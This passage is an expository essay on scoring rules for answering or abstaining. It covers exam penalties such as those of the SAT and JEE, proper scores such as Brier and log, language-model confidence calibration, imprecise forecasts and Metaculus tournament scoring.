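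A single penalty treats all mistakes alike, though a sign that overstates the limit is much more dangerous than one that understates it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) sets out the general version of Chow's approach, in which each kind of mistake has its own cost. The classifier gives the answer with the lowest expected cost unless abstaining has a lower cost.

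Suppose the chatbot assigns a 60% probability to a limit of 1,000 kg and 40% to a limit of 800 kg. Overstating the limit costs $2,000, while understating it costs $50 in wasted trips. The expected cost is $800 for answering "1,000 kg" and $30 for answering "800 kg", so the less likely answer is the better of the two, but the $20 call is better than either.

Sometimes nobody can express the two costs in the same unit, as when a clinic has to compare harm to patients with minutes of a doctor's time. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. The clinic can set a maximum error rate for the cases the classifier answers and have it answer as many as possible, or set a minimum coverage and have it make as few errors as possible. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as explicit costs, in which the classifier answers the cases with the lowest expected loss, up to some cut-off.

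A clinic that wants at most 5% errors shouldn't automatically set the threshold at 95%, because the 5% is an average over all answered cases, whereas the threshold applies to each case. If the classifier is 99% sure of half the cases and 92% sure of the rest, it can answer all of them with an error rate of 4.5%. A threshold of 95% would needlessly reject half of them.

Choosing a penalty is also difficult because one set of questions has to serve many uses. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm, which varies with the question, the application and the users. They prefer to state a confidence threshold openly, even an arbitrary one, so that developers don't have to agree on the right level of caution. Anthropic's net score for Claude Opus 4.6 subtracts 1 point for each error, which sets the threshold at 50%. In their 2026 paper, Kalai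 and colleagues call this threshold arguably better than zero but not right for every question.

### Penalties in multiple-choice exams

Exams are the oldest use of error penalties, and researchers were already comparing ways to correct for guessing in the 1920s. According to Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, critics of the first widely used multiple-choice tests objected that candidates could score points by luck. Test designers responded by assuming that a candidate either knows the answer or picks an option at random. With four options, a random guesser gets one question right for every three wrong, so the designers took off one point for every three wrong answers. For k options, this method, known as *formula scoring*, gives

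score = number right − number wrong / (k − 1)

For example, a candidate who gets 25 questions right and 12 wrong on a five-option test scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. The formula assumes that the 12 errors came from 15 blind guesses, of which 3 were right, and subtracts those 3 points.

Here L is 1/(k − 1), so the threshold t is 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. A blind guess is therefore worth zero on average, and a candidate who can rule out even one option should guess. Frary describes a candidate who can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions. Guessing among the other three should give 5 right and 10 wrong answers, for a gain of 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7 points.

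The SAT, a US university admissions test, used this formula until 2016. India's Joint Entrance Examination (JEE), which selects engineering students, has two stages with different marks.

| Exam | Options | Correct | Wrong | Blank | Threshold | Average result of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT before 2016 | 5 | 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| JEE Main | 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 20% | +0.25 marks |
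| JEE Advanced, a common scheme for questions with one correct option | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 25% | 0 |

On the old SAT, a student who could rule out two of the five options had a one in three chance of guessing right. Guessing was worth 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/4, or a sixth of a point per question on average.

JEE Main's penalty is too small to discourage blind guessing. A wrong answer loses a quarter of what a correct answer earns, as on the SAT, but with four options instead of five, a random choice is right more often. Twenty blind guesses gain 5 marks on average. A candidate who leaves those questions blank after hearing that the exam has "negative marking" misses out on that average gain.

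### What candidates do when errors cost points

*To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) shows that someone who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a blank under such formulas. The probabilities a candidate assigns to the k options add up to 1, so the likeliest option has a probability of at least 1/k, the threshold at which guessing and leaving a blank have the same expected score. The standard exam penalty of 1/(k − 1) therefore doesn't meet the first demand on a good score. The penalty would have to be larger to make abstaining the better choice for some candidates.

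Frary writes that for years exam candidates were commonly told not to guess if they were unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that people who ignored this advice would tend to score higher than equally able people who followed it. Later instructions usually encouraged candidates to guess if they could rule out an option. Budescu and Bar-Hillel consider even this advice problematic, though generally beneficial, for people who misjudge their own chances or care about something other than their expected score. Someone with a false belief about the subject, for instance, may confidently rule out the right answer.

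*Shut Up And Guess*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a student called Larry who refused on moral grounds to guess on a true-or-false test. A correct answer earned a point and a wrong one lost half a point, so random guessing gained a quarter of a point per question on average. Guessing on 30 questions had just over a 2% chance of lowering the total score. Larry guessed freely on another test that had no penalty. He is only one student, but Frary cites surveys in which some candidates wrongly believed that random guessing was likely to lower their scores.

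How much such people lose depends on whether they know more than they think, and Frary summarises the conflicting evidence. In a 1977 experiment by Cross and Frary, candidates went back to questions they had skipped under formula scoring and answered them without a penalty. They did better than chance, and the size of the gain was related to personality. Rowley and Traub found in the same year that people did better than chance even on questions where they believed they knew nothing. Angoff and Schrader compared large equivalent groups under the two sets of instructions in 1984 and concluded the opposite. Albanese then reanalysed their data and found above-chance results in one phase of the study, but raised concerns about its use of volunteers. The evidence tentatively suggests that candidates know somewhat more than they think, but it doesn't establish how many points a typical candidate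 loses.

Katherine Baldiga's *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014) tested whether men and women respond differently to a penalty for wrong answers. Participants answered practice questions from the SAT subject tests in US and world history, and the penalty varied between groups. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question. When a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point and the task was presented as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men. The women knew as much history as the men and were as confident in their answers. Differences in willingness to take risks explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored lower.

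Chile's high-stakes national university entrance exam also took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, until the authorities dropped the penalty for the 2015 admissions round. Coffman and Klinowski compared results before and after the change in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores* (2020). Women skipped many more questions than men under the penalty, and removing it reduced this gap. The gender gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high-performing candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

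Comparing different years can't rule out other changes in the exam or its candidates as well as an experiment can. But the Chilean result matches Baldiga's, where the experimenter controlled the penalty, and it shows that the effect isn't limited to people answering history questions in a laboratory. Such a gap can arise between two candidates who know the same amount. If each can rule out two of five options on 12 questions, the one who guesses scores 2 points more on average than the one who leaves them blank.

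With a penalty, scores can therefore reflect a candidate's attitude to risk or understanding of the instructions, as well as knowledge. Andra and Magnano (2011) describe a study in which formula scoring picked up "an additional trait" largely unrelated to the abilities of interest and made scores on a mathematical reasoning test significantly less valid. Frary points out that speed can matter too, because some candidates spend so long deciding whether to guess that they never reach questions they could have answered.

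### The case for keeping a penalty

*Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali, 2004) calls formula scoring "irrational" and recommends counting only right answers. If everyone answers every question, dropping the penalty doesn't change how candidates rank, because the formula score is then a rescaled count of right answers. The same holds on average if candidates leave questions blank only when they have no idea of the answer, and would guess on those questions if there were no penalty.

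The main argument for a penalty is that it can reduce the role of luck. Someone who guesses blindly on 20 four-option questions gets 5 right on average, but anything from 3 to 7 is common. Leaving the questions blank removes this variation. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) found formula scoring clearly better under a particular assumption about how candidates behave. In a later paper, summarised by Frary, Lord assumed that people skip only the questions they would otherwise answer at random. The experiments on skipped questions cast doubt on this assumption, since some people skip questions they would answer better than chance.

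In practice, penalizing wrong answers seems to have little benefit. Frary found no consistent advantage or disadvantage in the research up to 1988, and one of his own simulations, of moderately difficult tests without time pressure, showed no discernible gain in reliability or validity. He would consider a penalty mainly where many candidates would otherwise guess blindly, such as on a speed test, where people could fill in the remaining answers at random in the last seconds, or on a very hard qualifying exam with a low pass mark. Even then, he would want evidence that the scores improve and that the penalty doesn't harm too many cautious candidates.

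The length of the test matters as well. In a model described by the Paris School of Economics, the most efficient mark for a blank can be positive, which encourages unsure candidates not to answer. But on a test with many questions it becomes negative, because the examiner learns more by getting everyone to answer. Luck tends to even out over a long test. On that reasoning, noise from guessing is a weak argument for penalties on a benchmark as long as SimpleQA.

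The stronger argument for penalties on such a benchmark is that it should also measure how well a model judges when to abstain. An examiner who wants to know how much history a student has learned doesn't need to measure the student's attitude to guessing, but someone who asks a chatbot for an elevator's weight limit has to rely on its judgement about when to answer.

The evidence from exams comes from low thresholds, mostly around 20% to 33%, where leaving a question blank is usually a mistake. At a threshold of 75% or 90%, an answerer who has narrowed a question to two equally plausible options should abstain. The penalties that set such high thresholds would punish overconfidence much more than caution, so studies of exam candidates can't show who would lose most from them.

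## Asking for a probability instead of an answer

An error penalty fixes one threshold for everybody who uses the result, but the acronym needed a threshold of about 33% and the elevator sign needed 99%. A designer can avoid choosing a threshold by asking for a probability. If a chatbot gives a weight limit and adds that it is 95% sure, the technician can decide whether to call the manufacturer. This helps only if the chatbot reports its confidence honestly, so the score has to reward it for doing so.

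The most obvious score is the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, but it does not reward honesty. In Metaculus's example of a fair die, a forecaster who honestly gives a six a 17% chance scores 0.72 on average, while one who claims 5% scores 0.80. A forecast of 0% would score 0.83.

### How the Brier and log scores reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. For a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the expected score is

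p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an answer is correct with probability p and reports q expects a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes 80% and reports 80% expects a score of 0.16. Reporting 99% instead adds 0.19², which raises the expected score to about 0.196.

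The Brier score has to square the difference between forecast and outcome to reward honest forecasts. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, show that the plain difference rewards anyone who leans towards "yes" for claiming 100%. They also propose a Brier Index, which is 100% minus the square root of the average Brier score. They first described the index as strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score does, but corrected this after a reader pointed out the mistake. On a single question, someone who believes the probability is 80% expects an index of 68% from forecasting honestly and 80% from claiming certainty. The index is therefore a readable way to display finished results, but a poor basis for paying someone for one forecast.

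The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and higher is better. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the honest forecast, q = p, again has the highest expected score. In the die example, the honest forecast averages −0.45, compared with −0.54 for a forecast of 5% and −0.50 for 30%.

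Both scores are *strictly proper*, meaning that only the honest forecast gets the best expected score. A score is merely proper if other forecasts can tie with the honest one. Counting how often a forecaster is on the right side of 50% is merely proper, for example, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

The Brier and log scores differ most near 0% and 100%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared several agencies' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better (lower) Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinitely bad log score. That happens when a forecaster gives a probability of zero to something that then occurs. The economist Reinhard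 Selten objected in 1998 that the log score treats this as "an unforgivable sin". Metaculus avoids infinite losses by restricting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

### How "I don't know" becomes "50%"

Metaculus's baseline score rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and a perfect forecast earns 100. On a yes-or-no question it equals

100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome)

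| Belief and forecast | Points if the event happens | Points if it doesn't | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +3 |
| 70% | +49 | −74 | +12 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +53 |

The expected points are zero at 50% and rise more and more steeply as the belief gets stronger. Beliefs below 50% mirror these figures, so a graph of the last column is convex, or bowl-shaped.

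Under any proper score, an honest forecaster's expected score plotted against their belief is a convex curve. A fixed forecast of 80%, for example, has an expected score of −132 if the event is certain not to happen and +68 if it is certain to happen, rising by 2 points for every percentage point in between. This makes a straight line on the graph, and every other forecast has its own line. Honest forecasters always get the highest line at their own belief, so their curve is the upper edge of all these lines, which is convex. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that proper scores and convex curves correspond in this way, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain.

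The line for a 50% forecast is flat at zero, so the upper edge can never fall below zero. An honest forecaster therefore never expects to do worse by forecasting than by abstaining, which also earns zero. Someone with no idea can enter 50% and lose nothing, and someone who knows even a little expects to gain. However, the gain may be too small to justify the time it takes to enter the forecast. A forecaster who believes 55%, for example, expects only 0.7 points.

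The forecast that means "I don't know" depends on the question and isn't always 50%. The baseline score is zero for a forecast of 12.5% on each option of an eight-option multiple-choice question, or 1/365 on each date for the stranger's birthday. But if the question is whether the birthday is in autumn, a forecaster who knows nothing about the stranger should enter 25%, which scores 19 points on average. To give such a forecaster zero, the designer can subtract the score of a 25% forecast from everyone's result. Forecasters still do best by reporting their true probabilities, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on what they forecast. Peer scores use the other forecasters as the reference point instead.

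### Paying a small bonus for abstaining

Sometimes a designer wants people to abstain when they have little to add, perhaps because each forecast takes someone's time to read. Suppose abstaining earns 5 points on the baseline scale. Someone who believes 60% expects 3 points from forecasting, so they abstain. Someone who believes 65% expects 6.6 points, so they forecast. The two choices are equally good when

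100 × (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)) = 5

which happens when p is about 37% or 63%. Forecasters whose beliefs lie between these limits do best to abstain. Everyone else still reports honestly, because a bonus for abstaining can't change which forecast is best for someone who makes one.

Because the curve is convex, a flat line at 5 points crosses it in two places, and the abstainers form a single band between them. A designer can also choose the band first and work out the bonus from it. For everyone between 25% and 75% to abstain, the bonus must be 19 points, and for a band from 10% to 90% it must be 53. Someone who abstains on 100 questions under the 5-point bonus collects 500 points, so a total of 500 is no evidence of skill.

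These calculations all assume that forecasters want the highest average score. A forecaster who dislikes risk may prefer a safer report, as *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains. Suppose a forecaster receives $100 × (1 − Brier score). A forecast of 80% pays $96 if the event happens and $36 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% pays $75 either way. A forecaster who believes 80% but values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, does best to report about 74%. The designer can correct for this by squaring (1 − Brier score) in the formula, but only if they know how the forecaster values money. Risk-averse people would also take a bonus for abstaining more often than the 37% to 63% band suggests, much as Baldiga's cautious participants skipped questions they could have answered.

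### How one probability covers every threshold

Asking for a probability is closely related to asking someone to answer or abstain. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of simple scores, one for each threshold. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to Shuford and colleagues in 1966. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that when the event is that an answer is correct, the usual answer-or-abstain score is one of Schervish's simple scores, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on whether the answer is correct.

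Ten thresholds, 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, are enough to show how this works. At each threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0, as in the version of the score from Terven and colleagues. The examiner asks for one probability instead of ten decisions. A reply of 80% counts as answering at the eight thresholds below 80% and abstaining at 85% and 95%. The table gives the average score over all ten thresholds for three possible replies from someone who is really 80% sure.

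| Stated probability | Thresholds that count as answered | Average if correct | Average if wrong | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.42 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 8 | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.30 |

Overstating the probability loses points because it commits the person to answering at the 85% and 95% thresholds, where they should abstain. Understating it makes them abstain at 65% and 75%, where they should answer. Only the honest reply leads to the right decision at every threshold.

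These averages can also be converted into Brier scores. For the 80% reply, doubling the average and subtracting the result from 1 if the answer is correct, or from 0 if it is wrong, gives its Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.64. With ten thresholds, this works only for probabilities that are multiples of 10%. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) includes the short calculation for a continuous range of thresholds, which gives the Brier score for every forecast.

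The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights each by 1/(t(1 − t)), as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes, so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This is why the log score penalizes misplaced certainty so heavily. Designers can choose other weights to suit the decisions users face. According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the choice affects which mistakes matter most, but honest forecasting remains the best strategy as long as the weights cover the full range of thresholds. If a designer gave weight only to thresholds above 50%, forecasts of 10% and 40% would earn the same score, so the rule would be proper but not strictly proper.

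A designer who doesn't want to choose weights can plot the average loss at each threshold, a graph that Dimitriadis and colleagues call a Murphy curve. In the solar-flare data, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts had a lower curve than the Korean forecasts at every threshold, so they do better under any proper score. If two curves cross, the better forecaster depends on the threshold, and no single score can rank the two for every user.

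*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) deals with evaluators who can learn only whether a classifier's probability is above a chosen threshold. By varying the threshold at random, they can still estimate the classifier's Brier score without bias, though with more noise than if they knew the probabilities. An examiner could similarly estimate Brier scores from test-takers' choices to answer or abstain by setting a different penalty for wrong answers on each question, provided that the test-takers act on the penalties.

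### Why calibration error is not enough

Humanity's Last Exam asks models for their confidence and reports a *calibration error*, the gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. In mid-2025 most models had an error above 70%. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is not a proper measure of hallucination, because it can mislead in both directions. A model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right but states 0% confidence has an error of 100%, even though it never hallucinates.

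Replacing calibration error with the Brier score doesn't fully solve the problem, as a comparison of five imaginary models shows.

| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | Share correct minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, states 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always right, states 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Right half the time, always states 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right half the time, states 100% when right and 0% when wrong | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
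| Always right, states 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Calibration error doesn't distinguish a model that is right half the time and always states 50% from one that states 100% when it is right and 0% when it is wrong. The Brier score favors the second model, but it also gives a perfect score to a model that is always wrong and always states 0%. This doesn't matter in weather forecasting, because the forecaster doesn't control whether it rains. But a model chooses its own answer, so if it were scored only on the Brier score, it could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0%.

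Subtracting the Brier score from the share correct removes this loophole. The result is twice the average answer-or-abstain score over all thresholds. An answer with a probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states p honestly, so the model scores highest on average by giving its most likely answer and its true confidence. Developers can also use such scores as training rewards.

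Under this combined score, stating 0% earns the same as abstaining at every threshold, though the two may be quite different for the user. Kalai and colleagues argue that in many applications it is better to withhold an answer than to give it with low confidence, especially if users ignore the stated confidence. A probability report tests whether a model can identify when it should abstain, but doesn't test whether it would actually abstain in those cases.

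### Getting a probability for a free-text answer

Most language-model benchmarks require an answer in words, not a forecast of a named event. Listing every possible answer with a probability is impractical, so the evaluator needs the probability that the model's answer is correct. "I don't know" then corresponds to a low probability, not 50%. If a model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three possible dates, it should give the first date and state 40%.

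Moon measured a model's confidence in three ways. The first is to ask the model for a percentage after it has answered. The second, P(True), shows the model its answer in a new chat and asks whether it is correct. The evaluator uses the probabilities the model assigns to the two option letters, averaged over both orders of the options, instead of the reply itself. The third, P(IK), asks the model, before it answers, whether it knows the answer. Moon treats P(True) and P(IK) as probabilities of being correct only after adjusting them on questions with known answers.

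Stated percentages have a similar problem. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each reduced the calibration error. But in 2023, when Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four answers instead of one, calibration improved on two sets of questions and got worse on TriviaQA.

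An evaluator can correct for overconfidence by *recalibrating*, for instance by treating a stated 90% as 60% if only 60% of such answers are right. But the correction may not carry over to other questions. Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and used it to decide which questions open models should answer on another dataset, PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, this scored worse than telling the models to either answer or reply "I abstain". A benchmark that scores raw percentages tests how well a model reports its confidence as well as how much it knows. Recalibrating them first means the result no longer shows what a user would experience from the model's own statements.

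### Ignorance that is not a single probability

A forecast of 50% can come from someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times or from someone with no idea. An abstention bonus doesn't distinguish them, since both would take it. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that the second person's belief isn't a single number at all. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe an urn with ten balls, three red and seven of unknown colour, so the chance of drawing red is somewhere between 30% and 100%. In another example, someone finds a coin near a factory that makes only two kinds, one that lands heads 25% of the time and one that lands heads 75% of the time. The chance of heads is one of those two values, with nothing in between.

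Forecasters can report a range, with a lower and an upper probability, instead of a single probability. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, generalised the Brier score to such forecasts. In 2012 they proved that no strictly proper score, which would reward honest reports above all others, exists for these forecasts if the score is a single number and small changes in the forecast change it only slightly.

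The Brier score, for example, gives a forecast of 50% a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose a designer also lets people report the range from 40% to 60%, with a fixed penalty. If that penalty is below 0.25, people who believe exactly 50% will report the range instead. If it is above 0.25, people whose belief is the range will report 50%. If it is exactly 0.25, neither group has a reason to report truthfully. Making the penalty depend on the outcome doesn't help, because some precise forecast will always score at least as well as the range in both outcomes, or no better than it in both.

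Philosophers disagree about which assumption to give up. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Joyce would drop the requirement that accuracy is a single number, while Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb see the result as a reason to reject imprecise beliefs. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would drop the demand that a rational person regard only their own belief as rational. If Jules thinks the chance of rain is 90% and Jim thinks it is 90.1%, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler see no need for either man to consider the other irrational. A designer who takes this view would accept a score under which an honest range is among the best reports but not the only one.

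Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, try to keep the stronger guarantee by involving the person who will use the forecast. Without that person, they find, a proper score would have to be the same for every forecast, because someone with a range of beliefs often can't tell which of two reports has the better expected score. In their scheme, the user announces several ways of turning a range into one probability and picks one at random after receiving the forecast. In the urn example, the user might take the midpoint, 65%, or a point nearer the lower end, 37%. The user then acts on that probability and gives the forecaster a share of the benefit. Since any point in the range might be used, the forecaster has a reason to report both ends honestly. The scheme works only if forecasters judge their own prospects by the same randomly chosen method as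 the user.

Another approach keeps the ordinary scores but asks for more than one forecast. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that if forecasters list every forecast that would be best under some probability they consider possible, the list reveals their whole set of probabilities. For the trick coin, the list would contain 25% and 75%. But the result depends on how people make decisions. A forecaster who wants the best guaranteed result under the Brier score will report 50% whenever their range includes it, so the urn would look the same as a fair coin. Under another strictly proper score from the paper, the report with the best guaranteed result is about 58%.

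These results have not yet led to a standard way of scoring ranges. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest earlier work as mainly theoretical, with no complete procedure for finding the right score in practice. Checking ranges for calibration is not a substitute for scoring them. Under the definition in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), ranges are calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones, so a forecaster who answers "between 0% and 100%" to every question always passes.

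## Stopping forecasters from gaining by skipping hard questions

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score on each question they answer by reporting their true beliefs, but they can still choose which questions to answer. Suppose Dana enters a tournament with ten yes-or-no questions. She can answer five with 95% confidence and the other five with only 60%, and her confidence is justified in each case. If she honestly reports her confidence p, her expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 on each easy question and 0.24 on each hard one.

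| Expected result | Dana answers all ten | Dana skips the hard five |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| Total improvement over 50% forecasts (higher is better) | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Dana cuts her average Brier score by two-thirds by skipping the hard questions, even though her forecasts are no better. The second row adds up how far each forecast's score falls below 0.25, the score a 50% forecast always gets. An easy question adds about 0.20 to this total and a hard one 0.01, so Dana loses a little by skipping the hard ones.

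Sempere and Lawsen worked out that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip any question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p to improve that average. At 0.144, Dana should skip everything between about 17% and 83%. Once skipping those questions has lowered her average to 0.048, the range widens to between 5% and 95%. Some forecasts would then worsen her average whatever the outcome. A forecast of 60%, for example, scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, both worse than 0.048.

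Scoring each forecast against the crowd's can still reward skipping questions if the organiser averages the scores. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and one forecaster knows it won't happen. Entering 0% beats the crowd's Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. According to Sempere and Lawsen, good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question, so this perfect forecast would make such a forecaster's average worse.

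### Scoring everyone on the same list of questions

An organiser can prevent this by scoring everyone on the same list of questions and deciding in advance what a skipped question is worth. In Dana's tournament, a skipped question adds zero to her total improvement. The organiser could also divide each total by ten and report an average without changing anyone's rank. But if the organiser divides by the number of questions each person answered, forecasters can gain by skipping hard ones.

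The score given to a skipped question determines who should abstain, because a forecaster does best to answer whenever they expect to beat that score. In the second row of the table, a skipped question scores zero, the same as a 50% forecast, so an honest forecaster never expects to lose by answering. If the organiser instead added up plain Brier scores, where lower is better, a zero would count each skipped question as a perfect forecast, and nobody could beat a person who skipped them all.

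In *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) give forecasters the worst possible Brier score for every day without a forecast. Nobody can gain by skipping questions under this rule, but someone who knows nothing about a question has to enter 50% rather than honestly abstain. The organiser can't tell that entry from a carefully researched 50%.

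### How Metaculus scores a tournament

On Metaculus, a *peer score* is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of the others on the same question, multiplied by 100. The table shows the peer scores of three people who disagree about an event.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | +93 | −115 |
| Eli | 50% | +22 | +22 |
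| Femi | 20% | −115 | +93 |

Subtracting the others' average score from Dana's leaves Dana's best forecast unchanged and removes the advantage of easy questions. The scores on a question always add up to zero, so if all three forecasters enter 95% on an easy question and 60% on a hard one, they all score zero on both.

Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores over all questions, with zero for any they didn't forecast. It usually gives less weight to questions whose answers are closely tied to each other, so that one lucky call doesn't count several times.

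Each question's score is an average over the time the question is open. In an example from Metaculus, which uses baseline scores for simplicity, a forecaster makes no forecast on the first day of a five-day question, then enters 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The event happens, so their daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, with an average of 27. The 49 repeats because the 70% forecast stands until they replace it. Someone who expects a positive score therefore gains by starting early.

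The number of days has to be fixed in advance, like the list of questions. The question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve as "yes" at any time but as "no" only at the end. If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the resolution, an early landing would give the first few days far more weight. Forecasters could exploit this by entering nearly 100% at the start and lowering their forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by assigning a score of zero to each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

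Metaculus awards tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, and forecasters with a negative total get nothing. Someone with 200 points wins four times as much as someone with 100. Metaculus squares the totals to encourage people to answer every question and to start early. It calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions.

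The number of questions matters because squaring rewards risk. Suppose a forecaster takes a gamble that is equally likely to add or remove 50 points. If they have 1,000 points, the gamble raises the expected square of their total by only 0.25%. If they have 50, it doubles the expected square, because they end with either 100 points or none. In a short tournament, people with low totals therefore have a reason to exaggerate.

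### Hiding the crowd's forecast

Eli's forecast of 50% earned him 22 points whatever happened, though such a forecast may reflect no knowledge. He gained because his forecast fell between those of two people who disagreed. Sempere and Lawsen prove a more general result for the Brier score: the average of a group's forecasts always scores at least as well as its members do on average. If a platform shows the crowd's forecast and adds up scores relative to other people's, someone who knows nothing should copy the crowd instead of abstaining.

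Many Metaculus tournament questions begin with a *hidden period*, during which nobody can see the crowd's forecast. Metaculus (2022) explains that it added this period after considering a bot that copied the median forecast on every question. In one earlier tournament, such a bot would have come first and won around 15% of the prize money. If its owner had shared it with ten friends, the copies would almost certainly have won most of the prize money.

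The bot would have done so well partly because of the prize formula Metaculus used before March 2024. The formula multiplied a person's *coverage* by e raised to the power of their total relative score. Coverage here has a narrower sense, the share of a question's lifetime during which the person had a forecast standing, averaged over all questions. On a yes-or-no question, the relative score was the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the person gave the actual outcome to the probability the median forecast gave it. Copying the median scored zero, and e⁰ is 1, so a bot with full coverage kept its whole share.

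Metaculus illustrates the effect with a three-question tournament and a $1,000 prize pool.

| Entrant | Total relative score | Coverage | Prize | Prize if only the hidden period counts towards coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.23 | 83% | $108 | $149 |
| B | 1.85 | 75% | $779 | $799 |
| C | −0.89 | 67% | $45 | $52 |
| Bot | 0 | 42% | $68 | $0 |

The bot could adapt by entering 50% while the median was hidden and copying it afterwards. Metaculus tested this strategy on data from two past tournaments. If Metaculus had hidden the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration, the bot would have finished in the bottom half and won very little.

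Multiplying by coverage discouraged skipping more strongly than scoring a skipped question as zero does. In a ten-question tournament, skipping one question cut a person's prize by about a tenth, so they were better off forecasting it even if they expected to do slightly worse than the median. But the formula also paid people for taking part when they had nothing to add.

The exponential also rewarded exaggeration. Suppose everyone else enters 50% on a question and Dana believes 60%. An honest forecast multiplies her share by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it doesn't, or 1.04 on average. A forecast of 99% multiplies it by 1.98 or 0.02, which averages almost 1.2. With many competitors, her choice barely changes the total to be shared, so she wins more money on average by exaggerating. Adding questions doesn't help, because the same calculation applies to each one. Honest forecasts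 instead maximize the average logarithm of her winnings, which is the goal of the Kelly betting rule that Metaculus based the formula on. The squared total also rewards some risk, but this effect fades in a long tournament.

### The dispute over points that nobody could lose

In 2021 Metaculus ranked its members by points, a system it has since replaced. According to Metaculus, the points combined a part that didn't depend on other people's forecasts with one that did and that grew with the number of forecasters. Both parts were proper. But Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that on many questions a forecaster could gain points even if their forecast was as wrong as possible.

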